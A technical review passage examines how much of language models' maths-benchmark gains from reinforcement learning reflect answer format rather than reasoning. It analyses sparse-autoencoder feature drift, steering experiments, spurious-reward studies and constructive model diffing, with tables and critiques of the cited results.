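Ward and colleagues also trained a sparse autoencoder on the 448 numbers and found about 2,000 features. Most of the activity related to mathematical operators and syntax, numbers, formatting and phrases that direct the reasoning, so the small update contained the same mixture of content and layout as larger ones. They also tried to steer the model with individual adapter directions, but the results were inconclusive. Steering had little visible effect until its strength exceeded 50 times the normal level, when the model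 tended to write "Wait".

An experiment on much smaller models extends the evidence about hesitation to GSM8K. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?*, trained rank-16 LoRA adapters on three models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, using long solutions from three reasoning models. They blended each reasoning model with a short-answer model in varying proportions until the blend stopped writing long, reflective solutions. The adapters trained before that point shared 5 to 8 of their 16 directions.

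| Model, average over nine combinations | GSM8K accuracy | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on long solutions | 34.2% | 3,596 |
| Shared directions removed | 47.6% | 353 |
| Other directions removed | 39.3% | 3,268 |
| Trained on short solutions | 48.5% | 411 |

Accuracy rose when Kim and colleagues removed the shared directions, partly because fewer replies hit the length limit before reaching an answer. In several combinations, however, removing equally large random parts of the update suppressed hesitation nearly as well, so the effect was not always specific to the shared directions.

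Training on the long solutions also made these small models worse at maths. Their average score on MATH-500 fell from 26.9% before any of this training to 13.9% afterwards, and removing the shared directions raised it back to 24.7%. The models had learned to write like reasoning models but had not become more accurate, so there was no gain for the shared directions to explain.

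## How much of a GSM8K gain is answer format, and which features carry it

The small models that Kim and colleagues trained learned a style of reasoning without becoming more accurate. When training does raise a score, it helps to know what kind of improvement it reflects before looking for the features behind it. One way to find out is to train a model with a reward that ignores whether the answer is right, because any improvement under that reward can't come from feedback about correct answers.

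### Rewarding format alone

Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on 17,000 competition problems. One run rewarded replies with correct answers. Another rewarded replies that followed the expected layout and gave an answer that a program could read as valid mathematics, even if it was wrong. The two runs improved together for about the first 15 steps, which produced roughly 85% of the total improvement. After that, the format-only run barely improved.

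They repeated the comparison on other models. The scores below are averages over MATH-500, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. The last column is the gain from the format reward divided by the gain from the correctness reward.

| Model | Before | Format reward | Correctness reward | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 27.1 | 41.0 | 43.1 | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6 | 51.6 | 53.0 | 91% |
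| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2 | 62.6 | 64.5 | 77% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.3 | 13.2 | 13.1 | 101% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with extra maths training | 18.7 | 30.4 | 38.7 | 59% |
| Mathstral-7B | 23.6 | 27.7 | 32.9 | 44% |

Answer format accounts for a large share of the GSM8K gain in the Qwen models and a much smaller share in the Llama and Mistral ones. A figure such as 85% therefore applies to a particular model and training run, not to maths training in general.

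In a separate test on MATH-500, training the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with the format reward raised the proportion of replies in the right format from 87.3% to 96.3%, and accuracy from 61.7% to 70.1%. If the marking program counts every badly formatted reply as wrong, accuracy among the well-formatted replies rose only from 70.7% to 72.8%, compared with 77.9% after training with the correctness reward. On that assumption, the results suggest that the format reward mostly made more answers readable to the program, while the correctness reward also made more of the readable answers right.

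However, "format" can cover more than layout. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem about wind pressure on a sail. Before training, one of the model's replies to a test problem kept repeating the word "Highlight" and never gave an answer. A reward for any readable answer teaches such a model to finish its solutions, which is different from improving its layout or its arithmetic.

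Training on the sail problem raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 36.0% to about 74%. Rewarding any readable answer raised it by about 29 points. Rewarding the correct answer added another 7.4 points, although the proportion of boxed answers was similar. The model was solving its one training problem almost every time within 100 steps, but its average on six benchmarks rose by a further 3.4 points by step 1,540. With a different training problem, the average rose by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. Learning to box answers is unlikely to explain all of this later improvement.

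### When a format reward changes the method

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested even less informative rewards on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Its accuracy on MATH-500 was 49.4% before training.

| What earned a reward | Gain after 300 steps (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The most common of the model's own earlier answers | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
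| Chance alone (50%) | 21.4 |
| Anything in an answer box | 13.8 |

In the experiment by Shao and colleagues, rewarding format alone produced 47% of the gain from rewarding correct answers, compared with 92% on the same benchmark in the experiment by Xin and colleagues. Both groups used the same base model, the same algorithm and versions of the same training data. Part of the difference seems to come from when they measured. After 150 steps, Shao and colleagues' format-only model had reached 71.4% accuracy, a gain 76% as large as the one from rewarding correct answers at that point, so it must have lost accuracy later. The two groups also defined a good format differently.

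Shao and colleagues also found that the format reward helped by making the model write Python code more often. Before training, 325 of the model's 500 replies (65%) contained Python. Its accuracy was 60.9% on those replies and 35.0% on the rest, even though no program ran the code and the model wrote the output itself. After 150 steps of format-only training, 466 replies contained Python. When the researchers rewarded boxed answers only in replies without Python, the format reward stopped helping.

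The box therefore contributed little by itself. Training made the model use a method that it already had and that suited it better. Making it begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4% without training. The same sentence lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%, since that model isn't good at reasoning in code.

A feature that grew during such training might make the model start writing Python, much as the feature that He, Xiong and colleagues steered makes a model start writing steps. Lenient marking would not reveal this.

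Gains from random rewards are harder to explain, because these rewards push each token up as often as down. Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to the limit that GRPO places on each update. Suppose the limit stops an update from pushing a token further once its probability has changed by 20%. A token with a probability of 0.9 can't rise by 20% without exceeding 1, so the limit only restrains the downward pushes. An unlikely token can reach the limit in both directions. On balance, training strengthens whatever the model already tends to write. When the researchers removed the limit, random rewards no longer gave reliable gains. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) likewise finds that, under random rewards, updates limited in this way mainly change how varied the model's output is.

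The limit probably doesn't explain Xin and colleagues' results, because they set up their training so that it should never apply. Random rewards usually didn't improve Llama and OLMo models. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends random rewards as a control, and they would be just as useful in studies of features. If a feature grows as much under random rewards as under correct ones, its growth is weak evidence of learning to reason.

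Memorised test problems are a third possible source of gain. According to *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), contaminated benchmarks make reinforcement-learning results unreliable. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies layers that help switch a model from reasoning to recalling answers.

### Strict and lenient gains on GSM8K

GSM8K is easier than these competition problems, and many small models already answer it in a readable form. In *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained six such models with either a format reward or a confidence reward. The confidence reward was higher when the model concentrated its probability on a few possible next tokens, and it did not depend on whether the model's answers were correct. The table gives accuracy on the GSM8K test set.

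| Model | Before | Format reward | Confidence reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 38.1% | 39.3% | 49.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 85.7% | 86.6% | 85.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 74.5% | 75.4% | 74.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 85.2% | 85.7% | 86.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 90.6% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 95.6% | 95.7% | 96.7% |

The format reward never added more than 1.2 points. Models like these can already lay out an answer, so they have little to gain from a format reward. The confidence reward beat it in three of the six models, but only the margin on Mistral is clearly larger than chance would produce. On four harder benchmarks, confidence won 22 of 24 comparisons, but there the researchers trained each model on the test questions, without the answers. Only GSM8K had separate training problems.

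The results differ when the marking program requires a format that the model has only just learned. Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026), in *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on GSM8K with many combinations of rewards. Every combination included three fixed rewards, which gave up to five points for using the right tags and up to three for the right answer. They marked the results both strictly, requiring the tags, and flexibly, accepting a number from elsewhere in the reply.

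| Rewards added to the fixed three | Strict accuracy | Flexible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Five, one from each round of the search | 66.0% | 67.3% |
| The five highest-ranked | 65.1% | 67.2% |
| The three highest-ranked | 58.5% | 67.7% |
| The single best | 64.9% | 66.9% |

The best five-reward model beats the three-reward model by 7.5 points under strict marking, but the difference disappears under flexible marking. A researcher searching for the features behind the strict-marking difference would therefore be looking for features that help the model write tags.

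Ahmadi and colleagues do not report the untrained model's score under flexible marking, so we can't tell how much of the total gain came from answer format. The model trained with only the fixed rewards scored 43.8% under strict marking, but they do not report a flexible score for it either.

Du and colleagues report both gains. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on several datasets and tested each version on GSM8K. The reward required a correct number inside a wrapper, their term for answer tags or a box.

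| GRPO training data | Strict gain (points) | Lenient gain (points) | Replies with wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 23 | 5 | 86% |
| GSM8K and MATH | 23 | 10 | 89% |
| MATH | 14 | 8 | 51% |
| Harder MATH problems | 12 | 5 | 56% |

Training on GSM8K raised strict accuracy by more than four times as much as lenient accuracy. In one example, the base model works out that the answer is 7 but leaves out the tags around it. The trained model does essentially the same arithmetic and adds the tags. Lenient accuracy also rose, so format accounts for most of the improvement in these runs, but not all of it.

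### One dictionary for a whole training run

To find the features behind these gains, Du and colleagues saved the model every 50 steps during 600 steps of training. Counting the starting model, that gave them 13 checkpoints. They pooled activations from all of them to train their shared dictionary, a method they call Fixed-SAE Track. For each feature f, they average its strength over N prompts at each checkpoint t and measure how far that average moves:

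```
ā_f(t) = (1/N) · Σ z_f(i, t)      summed over prompts i = 1…N
Δ_f    = ā_f(T) − ā_f(0)
```

Here z_f(i, t) is the feature's strength on prompt i, and T is the last checkpoint. The drift Δ_f is positive if training amplified the feature and negative if training suppressed it. A feature whose average strength rises from 0.20 to 0.67 has a drift of +0.47.

Most of the change at layer 27, close to the output, involved about ten features. Du and colleagues also trained dictionaries at other layers for comparison. The largest drift at each layer rose from 0.013 at layers 6 and 13 to 0.017 at layer 20, 0.032 at layer 24 and 0.060 at layer 27. About 86% of the total amplification happened in the first 50 steps.

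They then looked at which generated tokens made each feature fire. The table shows four of these features and their drift in three training runs. REINFORCE is a simpler reinforcement-learning algorithm than GRPO.

| Feature | Fires on | GRPO, hard problems | GRPO, mixed problems | REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4974 | arithmetic operators | +0.47 | +0.81 | +0.16 |
| 11240 | the start of a new step | +0.28 | +0.63 | +0.11 |
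| 9724 | the edges of LaTeX formulas | +0.20 | +0.52 | +0.13 |
| 924 | people, objects and units in the problem | −0.29 | −0.38 | −0.55 |

These values are about ten times larger than those in the layer comparison, and Du and colleagues do not explain why. Another amplified feature, 4762, fires on paragraph and step boundaries, and another suppressed one, 7384, fires on connecting text. Du and colleagues conclude that training mainly amplified features tied to the structure of a solution and did not reshape those tied to the content of the problem.

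Some of the supporting evidence is strong: the four features moved in the same direction in all three runs, and the most amplified features in models with 3 and 7 billion parameters fire on similar tokens. But the exact set of amplified features is not very stable. The lists of most amplified features under GRPO and REINFORCE had an overlap of only 0.28 (the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one), compared with 0.61 for the most suppressed features.

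Du and colleagues also selected features whose strength rose or fell with the reward, and again found mostly paragraph breaks and section markers. But with only 13 checkpoints, any feature that rises steadily will correlate with a steadily rising reward. This second method therefore adds less independent support than its correlations of around 0.9 suggest.

### Activations from a single token

The choice of activations may have favoured format features. Du and colleagues trained the dictionary on activations from the last token of each prompt and measured drift at the same position. This late in the network, the activation at that position mainly helps choose the first token of the reply, so the drift probably reflects how the model begins its answer more than how it calculates.

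In the pencil problem, the model has to work out 36 and 28 several tokens into the reply. A feature that helps with the subtraction might not be active at the end of the prompt, so its measured drift would be zero even if training had greatly strengthened it. A dictionary trained without activations from the middle of solutions may not have a feature for the subtraction.

Du and colleagues do use generated tokens to name the features, but the dictionary learned to rebuild activations at the end of prompts. Even there it misses over half the variance, and they do not report how well it rebuilds activations inside a solution. A feature can also play a different role at the two positions. For example, the direction that fires on a multiplication sign in the middle of a solution might, at the end of a prompt, make the model more likely to open with an equation. Training the dictionary on tokens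 from whole solutions and measuring drift separately for digits, operators and line breaks would be a fairer search for a chain-of-thought circuit.

### Steering with the amplified features

To test whether the amplified features cause the gain, Du and colleagues added their directions to the base model's residual stream at layer 27:

```
x′ = x + α · (sum of the directions of the amplified features)
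```

They tried four values of the strength α. Their confidence intervals imply a sample of 120 problems, so the table also gives the number of replies in brackets.

| Model | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Replies with wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 5.0% (6) | 27.5% (33) | 9.2% (11) |
| Steered, α = 5 | 7.5% (9) | 25.0% (30) | 31.7% (38) |
| Steered, α = 10 | 19.2% (23) | 33.3% (40) | 60.0% (72) |
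| Steered, α = 15 | 11.7% (14) | 20.0% (24) | 46.7% (56) |
| Steered, α = 20 | 0.0% (0) | 0.8% (1) | 3.3% (4) |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% (21) | 30.8% (37) | 53.3% (64) |

At its best strength, steering produces slightly more wrapped answers and slightly higher strict accuracy than training does. Random directions do not produce the same peak. This is good evidence that the amplified features can make the model put its answers in the rewarded format.

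According to the paper's abstract, steering recovers around 80% of the performance gain from training, but no row of this table gives that figure. For strict accuracy, steering added 14.2 points and training added 12.5, so steering recovered 114% of the gain. For lenient accuracy, the share is meaningless because training added four correct answers and steering added seven. Dividing steering's gain of 14.2 points by the trained model's final score of 17.5% gives 81%, but the match may be a coincidence, and the result is not a share of the gain. The abstract's claim makes sense only for strict accuracy, which depends heavily on the wrapper, so it does not mean that steering recovers 80% of an improvement in reasoning.

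This short training run mostly taught the model to wrap its answers in tags. We can estimate how much of the strict gain came from this by treating strict accuracy as lenient accuracy times the tag-rate. The product rises from 2.5% to 16.4%. If only the tag-rate had changed, the product would have reached 14.7%, which accounts for 87% of the rise. If we count the change in lenient accuracy first, the tag-rate accounts for 98%.

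Both calculations rest on very low baseline scores. Prabhudesai and colleagues measured 74.5% on GSM8K for the same starting model, compared with 27.5% here. Du and colleagues do not name the dataset for the steering test or give the maximum reply length. Harder problems, an unhelpful prompt or replies that ran out of tokens could each explain the low baseline. The last two would leave room for an unusually large gain from better presentation.

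The sample is also small. The 95% confidence interval for strict accuracy runs from 13.1% to 27.1% with steering and from 11.7% to 25.3% after training. Du and colleagues chose the best of four strengths after seeing the results, which favours steering a little. They also steered with all the amplified features at once, so we can't tell whether the features for operators, step breaks or formula edges produced most of the gain.

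They also do not report ablating the amplified features from the trained model. They ablated seven format features, which changed lenient accuracy by less than a point, but none of these was among the amplified features they describe. The steering experiment therefore tests whether the amplified features are sufficient to write the wrapper, not whether they are necessary, and the trained model might rely on other features to write it.

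In a different evaluation, worked examples in the prompt raised the base model's accuracy on GSM8K from 39.6% to 74.8%, close to the trained model's 76.0%. On MATH-500, they raised it from 36.0% to 45.2%, far short of the trained model's 61.4%. On GSM8K, a few examples can therefore produce nearly all of the gain that training did. The examples demonstrate steps as well as layout, so this doesn't prove that the gain was only format, but it suggests that the base model already had most of the arithmetic it needed.

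### What longer training adds

The scores levelled off during the first 600 steps because the training schedule kept shrinking the updates. When Du and colleagues trained for another 2,000 steps from that point with constant-size updates, lenient accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. By then 98.3% of replies had the wrapper, so strict accuracy was also 40.8%. They describe this as a modest but genuine gain in reasoning.

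The starting figures in the table seem to belong to the base model rather than the model from which training restarted, because they include a tag rate of 10.8%, and the shorter run had already reached 53.3%. The 10.8-point rise in lenient accuracy therefore probably covers all the training. Since lenient accuracy had hardly moved in the shorter run, most of the rise would still have come late. This fits the continued improvement in the one-example experiment.

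If the sample was again 120 problems, the trained model answered 13 more correctly, a gain of about 11 percentage points. The standard error of the difference is about 6 points, so the gain is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. Comparing the two models problem by problem would give a more precise estimate.

Part of the gain could also come from marking errors. Under the lenient rule, the answer is taken from a box if there is one, then from answer tags, and otherwise from the last number in the reply, which may not be the answer. Once almost every reply has a box or tags, these errors become rare, and lenient accuracy rises without any improvement in the arithmetic. Checking a sample of the base model's replies that were marked wrong by hand would show how often this happened.

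Longer training can also produce high scores without written-out solutions. In one long run on an enlarged set of MATH problems, the average reply to a training prompt shrank from 205 tokens to 9, while the reward stayed high. The model wrote little more than the answer tag. The reward required the right number, so the model had probably memorised many of the answers. It still wrote solutions of normal length for new problems.

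### Problems the base model could already solve

Du and colleagues next asked whether training had made new problems solvable. They tested a different model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, always taking its most likely next token, and found 29 GSM8K problems that it got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. They then sampled 64 varied solutions to each of these problems from the base model. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k samples is correct.

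| Samples (k) | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@k | 0.235 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

The base model solved all 29 problems at least once in 64 attempts. Some right answers may have come from faulty working, but lucky guesses can hardly explain a success rate of 23.5% on single attempts. Xin and colleagues found something similar on MATH-500, where at least one of 64 samples was correct for 94.0% of problems before training and 94.4% after training with the correctness reward.

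Du and colleagues conclude that training makes successful solutions more likely but does not create new ones. That is a reasonable description of these 29 problems, but it doesn't identify which features changed. If the base model subtracted in the pencil problem a quarter of the time and added otherwise, training it to subtract reliably would improve its choice of operation, which is part of a chain-of-thought circuit, even though it could already produce the right solution. The pass@k result would look the same if the model had only stopped rambling or started writing its answers in a box.

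### The arithmetic features

The strongest evidence about computation comes from a separate group of features, which Du and colleagues call R. They kept only features that met four conditions:

- They were strong in the base model's rare correct solutions.
- They distinguished difficult maths prompts from trivial ones.
- Training amplified them on GSM8K, MATH-500, AMC and AIME.
- They were among the most important features late in the reply.

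Du and colleagues name six members of the group but don't give its full size. None of the six is among the operator, step or formula features described above. The researchers ablated R by subtracting each feature's contribution wherever that feature fired in the trained model.

| Test | Effect of ablating R |
|---|---|
| GSM8K, lenient | 35.8% to 24.2% |
| MATH-500, lenient | 20.8% to 11.7% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | about −2 points |
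| Logical deduction and school science questions | almost none |

Ablating random groups of the same size had almost no effect on accuracy. In one GSM8K example, the model without R still wrote a solution that looked orderly, but it changed the numbers from the problem and got intermediate results wrong. Ablating the seven format features changed the look of the text but left the answer correct. This is the expected pattern if R is part of the computation and the format features are not.

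Several details weaken that conclusion. Features selected for importance late in the reply probably fire more often and more strongly than random ones. Hoang and colleagues matched their random features for both frequency and strength, whereas Du and colleagues mention matching only for group size. The same table lists a drop of 30 points on GSM8K, and drops of 34 to 37 points across four training algorithms. Those can't come from the evaluation in which accuracy started at 35.8%, since a drop of 37 points would take it below zero. Attempts to repeat the ablation in the 3- and 7-billion-parameter models were inconclusive.

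The ablation also can't show that R carries the gain from training. Removing R lowered the score by 11.6 points, more than any of the lenient gains on GSM8K in the earlier table. As with the invented multiplication features, the loss must therefore include some ability that the base model already had.

Injecting R into the base model is a more direct test of the gain. Holding the features at a fixed strength raised accuracy by at most 6 points, less than a fifth of the roughly 34 points gained from training. Du and colleagues observed that R stays active throughout the trained model's reply but fades during the base model's. They suggest that reasoning depends on a computation the model has to sustain, which fixed-strength injection can't replace.

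That may be right, but R would also fail this test if its features carry particular numbers or operations, because a fixed strength can't supply the right one at each token. The fading activity might also be a result of the base model's solutions going wrong rather than the cause. Cross-model patching of R would help separate these explanations, and swapping R between two versions of the pencil problem would test whether it carries the intermediate result.

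### Format or content: the case of operators

The most prominent amplified feature, 4974, is hard to classify as either formatting or reasoning. Du and colleagues group operators with line breaks and delimiters as scaffolding. Their steered model wrote more operators and fewer content words, which fits a change in style from sentences to equations. A model that writes "3*12 = 36" instead of "that makes 36 pencils" has changed its notation but may not have computed anything new.

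Writing the equation could still help, because it puts both numbers and the operation next to where the result has to appear, which makes them easier for attention heads to find. If so, the feature would improve the arithmetic without performing any of it, just as an end-of-input marker helps an iteration head attend to the right position. If feature 4974 activates more strongly before a correct operator than before a wrong one, it may help choose the operation, which would make it a candidate for a chain-of-thought circuit.

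The label "arithmetic operators" fits all three possibilities. An experimenter could tell them apart by comparing the feature's strength just before the model writes a plus or minus sign, in problems that differ only in which sign is correct. The experimenter could then steer feature 4974 separately from the step and formula features, and count wrong operations as well as missing wrappers, to see which part of the gain it affects.

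## Rebuilding the gain by steering the base model

Du and colleagues recovered little of the gain by holding their arithmetic features at a fixed strength in the base model. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, steer the base model only at selected points and choose the direction separately at each one. They call this constructive model diffing. They try to rebuild the fine-tuned model's performance from the base model and a few added parts, rather than list the differences between the two models.

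### How the steered model works

The method has five steps:

1. Split the fine-tuned model's solutions into sentences and average the activations within each sentence.
2. Train a very small sparse autoencoder on these averages. Venhoff and colleagues tried dictionaries of 5 to 50 features and kept 5 to 15 for each model. Each feature becomes a category of reasoning behaviour, such as listing the given data, and a language model names it after reading the sentences that activate it.
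3. Run the base model over the fine-tuned model's solutions and find the positions where the two models prefer different next tokens. Label each position with the category that is most active in the fine-tuned model.
4. Train one steering vector per category for the base model, along with a small network that sets the steering strength. The training makes the fine-tuned model's token more probable at the positions where the models disagree.
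5. Run both models together on a new problem. If they agree on the next token, write it. If they disagree, let the autoencoder pick a category, add that category's vector to the base model's activations and write the token that the steered base model prefers.

A dictionary this small is fairly stable. Venhoff and colleagues retrained one autoencoder five times from different random starting points, and on average 93% of the features in one run had a close match in another. They cite about 30% for large autoencoders.

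They measure success by the gap recovered, which is the gain from steering as a share of the gain from fine-tuning. Two of their GSM8K results are very different:

| Base model | Fine-tuned by | Base | Steered | Fine-tuned | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | reinforcement learning | 71.5% | 90.7% | 93.4% | 19.2 / 21.9 = 88% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | distillation | 45.6% | 44.0% | 94.3% | −1.6 / 48.7 = −3% |

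The full experiment covered nine pairs of models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, tested on GSM8K, MATH-500 and a further set of MATH problems. For the four models trained by reinforcement learning, all from the Open-Reasoner-Zero family, steering recovered about 76% of the gap on average, while changing the activations at only 5–12% of tokens. For the four models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, Venhoff and colleagues give an average of 11%, which matches the average over GSM8K and MATH-500 but falls to 8.5% when the third test is included. Steering recovered almost nothing in the two smallest distilled pairs and about 15–20% in the two largest. It recovered about 20% for QwQ-32B, whose developers used imitation and then reinforcement learning.

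The two rows in the table come from different model families, so they don't isolate the effect of the training method. The 32-billion-parameter models are a fairer comparison because all three started from Qwen2.5-32B. Among these, steering again recovered much more of the gap for the model trained only by reinforcement learning.

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, whereas distillation adds new ones. They infer the claim about distillation by elimination. Both kinds of fine-tuned model have similar benchmark scores and categories of similar quality, so they reason that the difference must lie in how well the vectors work in the base model.

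### How much the fine-tuned model gives away

The steered model is more than a base model with a few vectors added, because the fine-tuned model reads every token and marks every disagreement. Suppose the base model has calculated the 36 pencils and is about to write "36+8", while the fine-tuned model would write "36-8". The autoencoder might choose a category for calculation steps, but its vector is the same for every problem, so it can't specify subtraction. The disagreement still shows that the fine-tuned model would not write the plus sign, and a small push may be enough to move the base model to its second most likely token.

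That second choice is often the right one. *Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by reinforcement learning, at positions where training had clearly changed the probabilities. The trained model's most probable token was also the base model's most probable in about 30% of cases, and was among the base model's top three in over 80% of cases for one version and over 90% for the other. So when the two models' top tokens differed, the trained model's top token ranked second or third in the base model at least 70% of the time.

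The vectors were also trained on the fine-tuned model's next tokens. Venhoff and colleagues are surely right that 5 to 15 vectors are too few to memorise solutions, but memorisation is unnecessary if the fine-tuned model is used at each step to detect where the base model is about to diverge from it.

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how much such hints can achieve without steering vectors. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and tested it on 120 AIME problems. They then generated solutions with the base model, but used the trained model's token wherever the two models' top-ranked tokens differed, at about 4% of positions.

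| Model | Accuracy on one attempt | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.0% | – |
| Base, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% |
| Base, same opening, with its own favourite token at each disagreement | 14.7% | 51% |
| Base, with the trained model's token at each disagreement | 18.4% | 91% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 100% |

Copying a few tokens therefore reproduces nearly all of the gain. Meng and colleagues found the same with the larger model. Replacing about 38 tokens in each of the base model's solutions with tokens from one of their trained versions raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 8% to over 25%, the trained version's own level. Putting about 29 of the base model's tokens into the trained version's solutions lowered accuracy to about 8% again. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) also reports that a few replacements restore the trained model's accuracy.

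These experiments support the idea that reinforcement learning changes a small number of decisions. They also make the 76% less surprising, because the steered model receives hints at the same kind of position. A useful baseline would skip the vectors and take the base model's second most likely token at every disagreement. If that recovered most of the gap, the vectors would explain little of the gain.

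The copied tokens give some idea of what those decisions are. Zhang and colleagues classified 9,099 replacements in successful solutions to problems that the base model failed 16 times. Ordinary words made up 74.7%, mathematical formatting 11.8%, numbers 2.2%, and openings and pauses such as "Wait" 2.1%. Training evidently changed few of the numbers directly, and *Sparse but Critical* reports that the positions training changed least were mostly numerals, operators and other parts of formulas. However, one replaced word can lead to a different equation several tokens later, so a change in method may be counted as a change in wording.

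### What the controls rule out

In each of their controls, Venhoff and colleagues randomise only one of the category, the vectors or the positions. Their 2025 preprint gives results for the first two controls on MATH-500, with Qwen2.5-32B as the base model and QwQ-32B as the fine-tuned one. In that version, they used a vector for the fine-tuned model's overall style alongside the category vectors.

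| Steering | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 63.4% |
| General vector only | 76.8% |
| General vector and a random category | 77.8% |
| General vector and random directions | 77.2% |
| General vector and the chosen category | 84.4% |
| Fine-tuned model | 86.4% |

The chosen categories add 7.6 points to the gain from the general vector alone, while random categories or directions add almost nothing. Disturbing the base model at the right moment was therefore not enough here. This counts against the simplest version of the second-choice explanation, unless the random directions were too weak to change the model's choice.

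But the general vector alone produced 13.4 of the 21 points gained (64%). A language model compared 500 pairs of replies written with and without this vector. The unsteered model wrote terse numbered steps and went straight to the formulas. With the vector, it restated the problem, explained its approach and checked intermediate results in connected prose. Some of this change could be better reasoning, but much of it is presentation.

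Randomising the positions tests whether the timing matters. Losing much of the gain would fit the claim that training teaches a model when to use its abilities. It would fit the objection equally well, because the timing comes from the fine-tuned model. To separate the two, someone would have to predict the positions from the base model alone and measure how much of the gain remained.

Zhang and colleagues tried simple rules of this kind, with poor results. When they forced the base model to write "Wait" at the start of any new section that came straight after a formula, accuracy fell from 10.0% to 4.5%. The trained model writes "Wait" nearly six times per solution, so the word itself is not harmful, but a fixed rule inserts it whether or not there is anything to check. They suggest a more direct test: keep only the trained model's reflective words, in the positions where it wrote them, and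 compare them with a rule that inserts the same number elsewhere.

### Mechanisms, phrases and format

Venhoff and colleagues define a reasoning mechanism as an operation such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. Their categories are broader than that. These four come from the 7-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning:

| Category | Sentence that activates it most |
|---|---|
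| Listing given data | "The cash price of the motorcycle is $275." |
| Performing calculation steps | "Now, perform the multiplication:" |
| Outline headings | "- War and Security Studies:" |
| Stepwise analysis | "Let's break down the question and explore Nagel's views on skeptical arguments:" |

Outline headings are layout. The example sentence for calculation steps introduces a multiplication without doing it. In the preprint's list for the distilled Llama model, the example for verifying intermediate steps, "Wait, but hold on, is that correct?", is only a request for a check. A vector trained on such a category could work by making the base model write the phrase, which the model then continues as it usually would. The categories are therefore open to the same doubt as the cue-driven features that Ma and colleagues rejected. Comparisons with random vectors or random positions would not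 resolve that doubt. Paraphrased sentences without the stock phrases would be a better test.

The autoencoder was trained on activations averaged over whole sentences, but during steering Venhoff and colleagues apply it to the activation at a single token. A category that fits the sentence well may not describe the decision at that token.

Steering may raise the base model's score partly by getting it to write out its reasoning, rather than by improving the reasoning itself. In the final version of the experiment, only the fine-tuned models received a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning. The comparison between the steered and unsteered base models is fair because both received the same prompt, but the unsteered model may have scored only 71.5% partly because it often skipped the steps. In earlier experiments, single features and single words helped by starting written reasoning. For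 example, the opening word "Alright", which has no mathematical content, recovered 35% of the gain in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

Base models also have trouble finishing their replies. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on AIME, 12.2% of the base model's replies contained no final answer and 6.7% ended in repetition. The two models' predictions will differ where the fine-tuned model would stop and the base model would continue, so the steering may bring the reply to an end. Counting unfinished replies before and after steering would show how much this contributes to the gain.

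Lenient grading deals with only one of these problems. Venhoff and colleagues' code can use a language model to compare the full reply with the reference answer, so a correct number in an unusual place still counts. The choice of grading method can change the score a lot. In *Reproducibility Report for ‘Base Models Know How to Reason’*, an unfinished student project, Nasvytis (2025) ran the preprint's smallest pair on ten GSM8K problems and graded the replies with the alternative method, which extracts a number from the text. This method marked several correct steered replies wrong, including one that put 18 in a box and then continued the sentence with "dollars every day at the farmers' market". A check by hand found six of the ten steered replies correct, the same as for the base model. A lenient grader removes this error, but a reply with no answer, or no working, still fails.

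### Weak vectors or new mechanisms

A high recovery shows that a set of vectors and hints is enough to raise the score. A low recovery is harder to interpret because better vectors might have worked, and this paper's history is a good reason for caution.

| Base and fine-tuned model | Gap recovered, 2025 preprint | Gap recovered, 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B | 91% (MATH-500) | about 20% (average) |
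| Qwen2.5-32B and distilled version | 57% (MATH-500), 82% (GSM8K) | about 15–20% (average) |
| Qwen2.5-14B and distilled version | 60% (MATH-500) | about 15–20% (average) |
| Llama-3.1-8B and distilled version | 37% (GSM8K) | −3% (GSM8K) |

The two columns do not always use the same tests, but the drop is too large for that to be the main cause. The method also changed a great deal. In the preprint, Venhoff and colleagues tried several steering strengths at each token and kept the result that was most probable under the fine-tuned model. This gave the fine-tuned model more influence over the text. They also prompted the base model to reason step by step.

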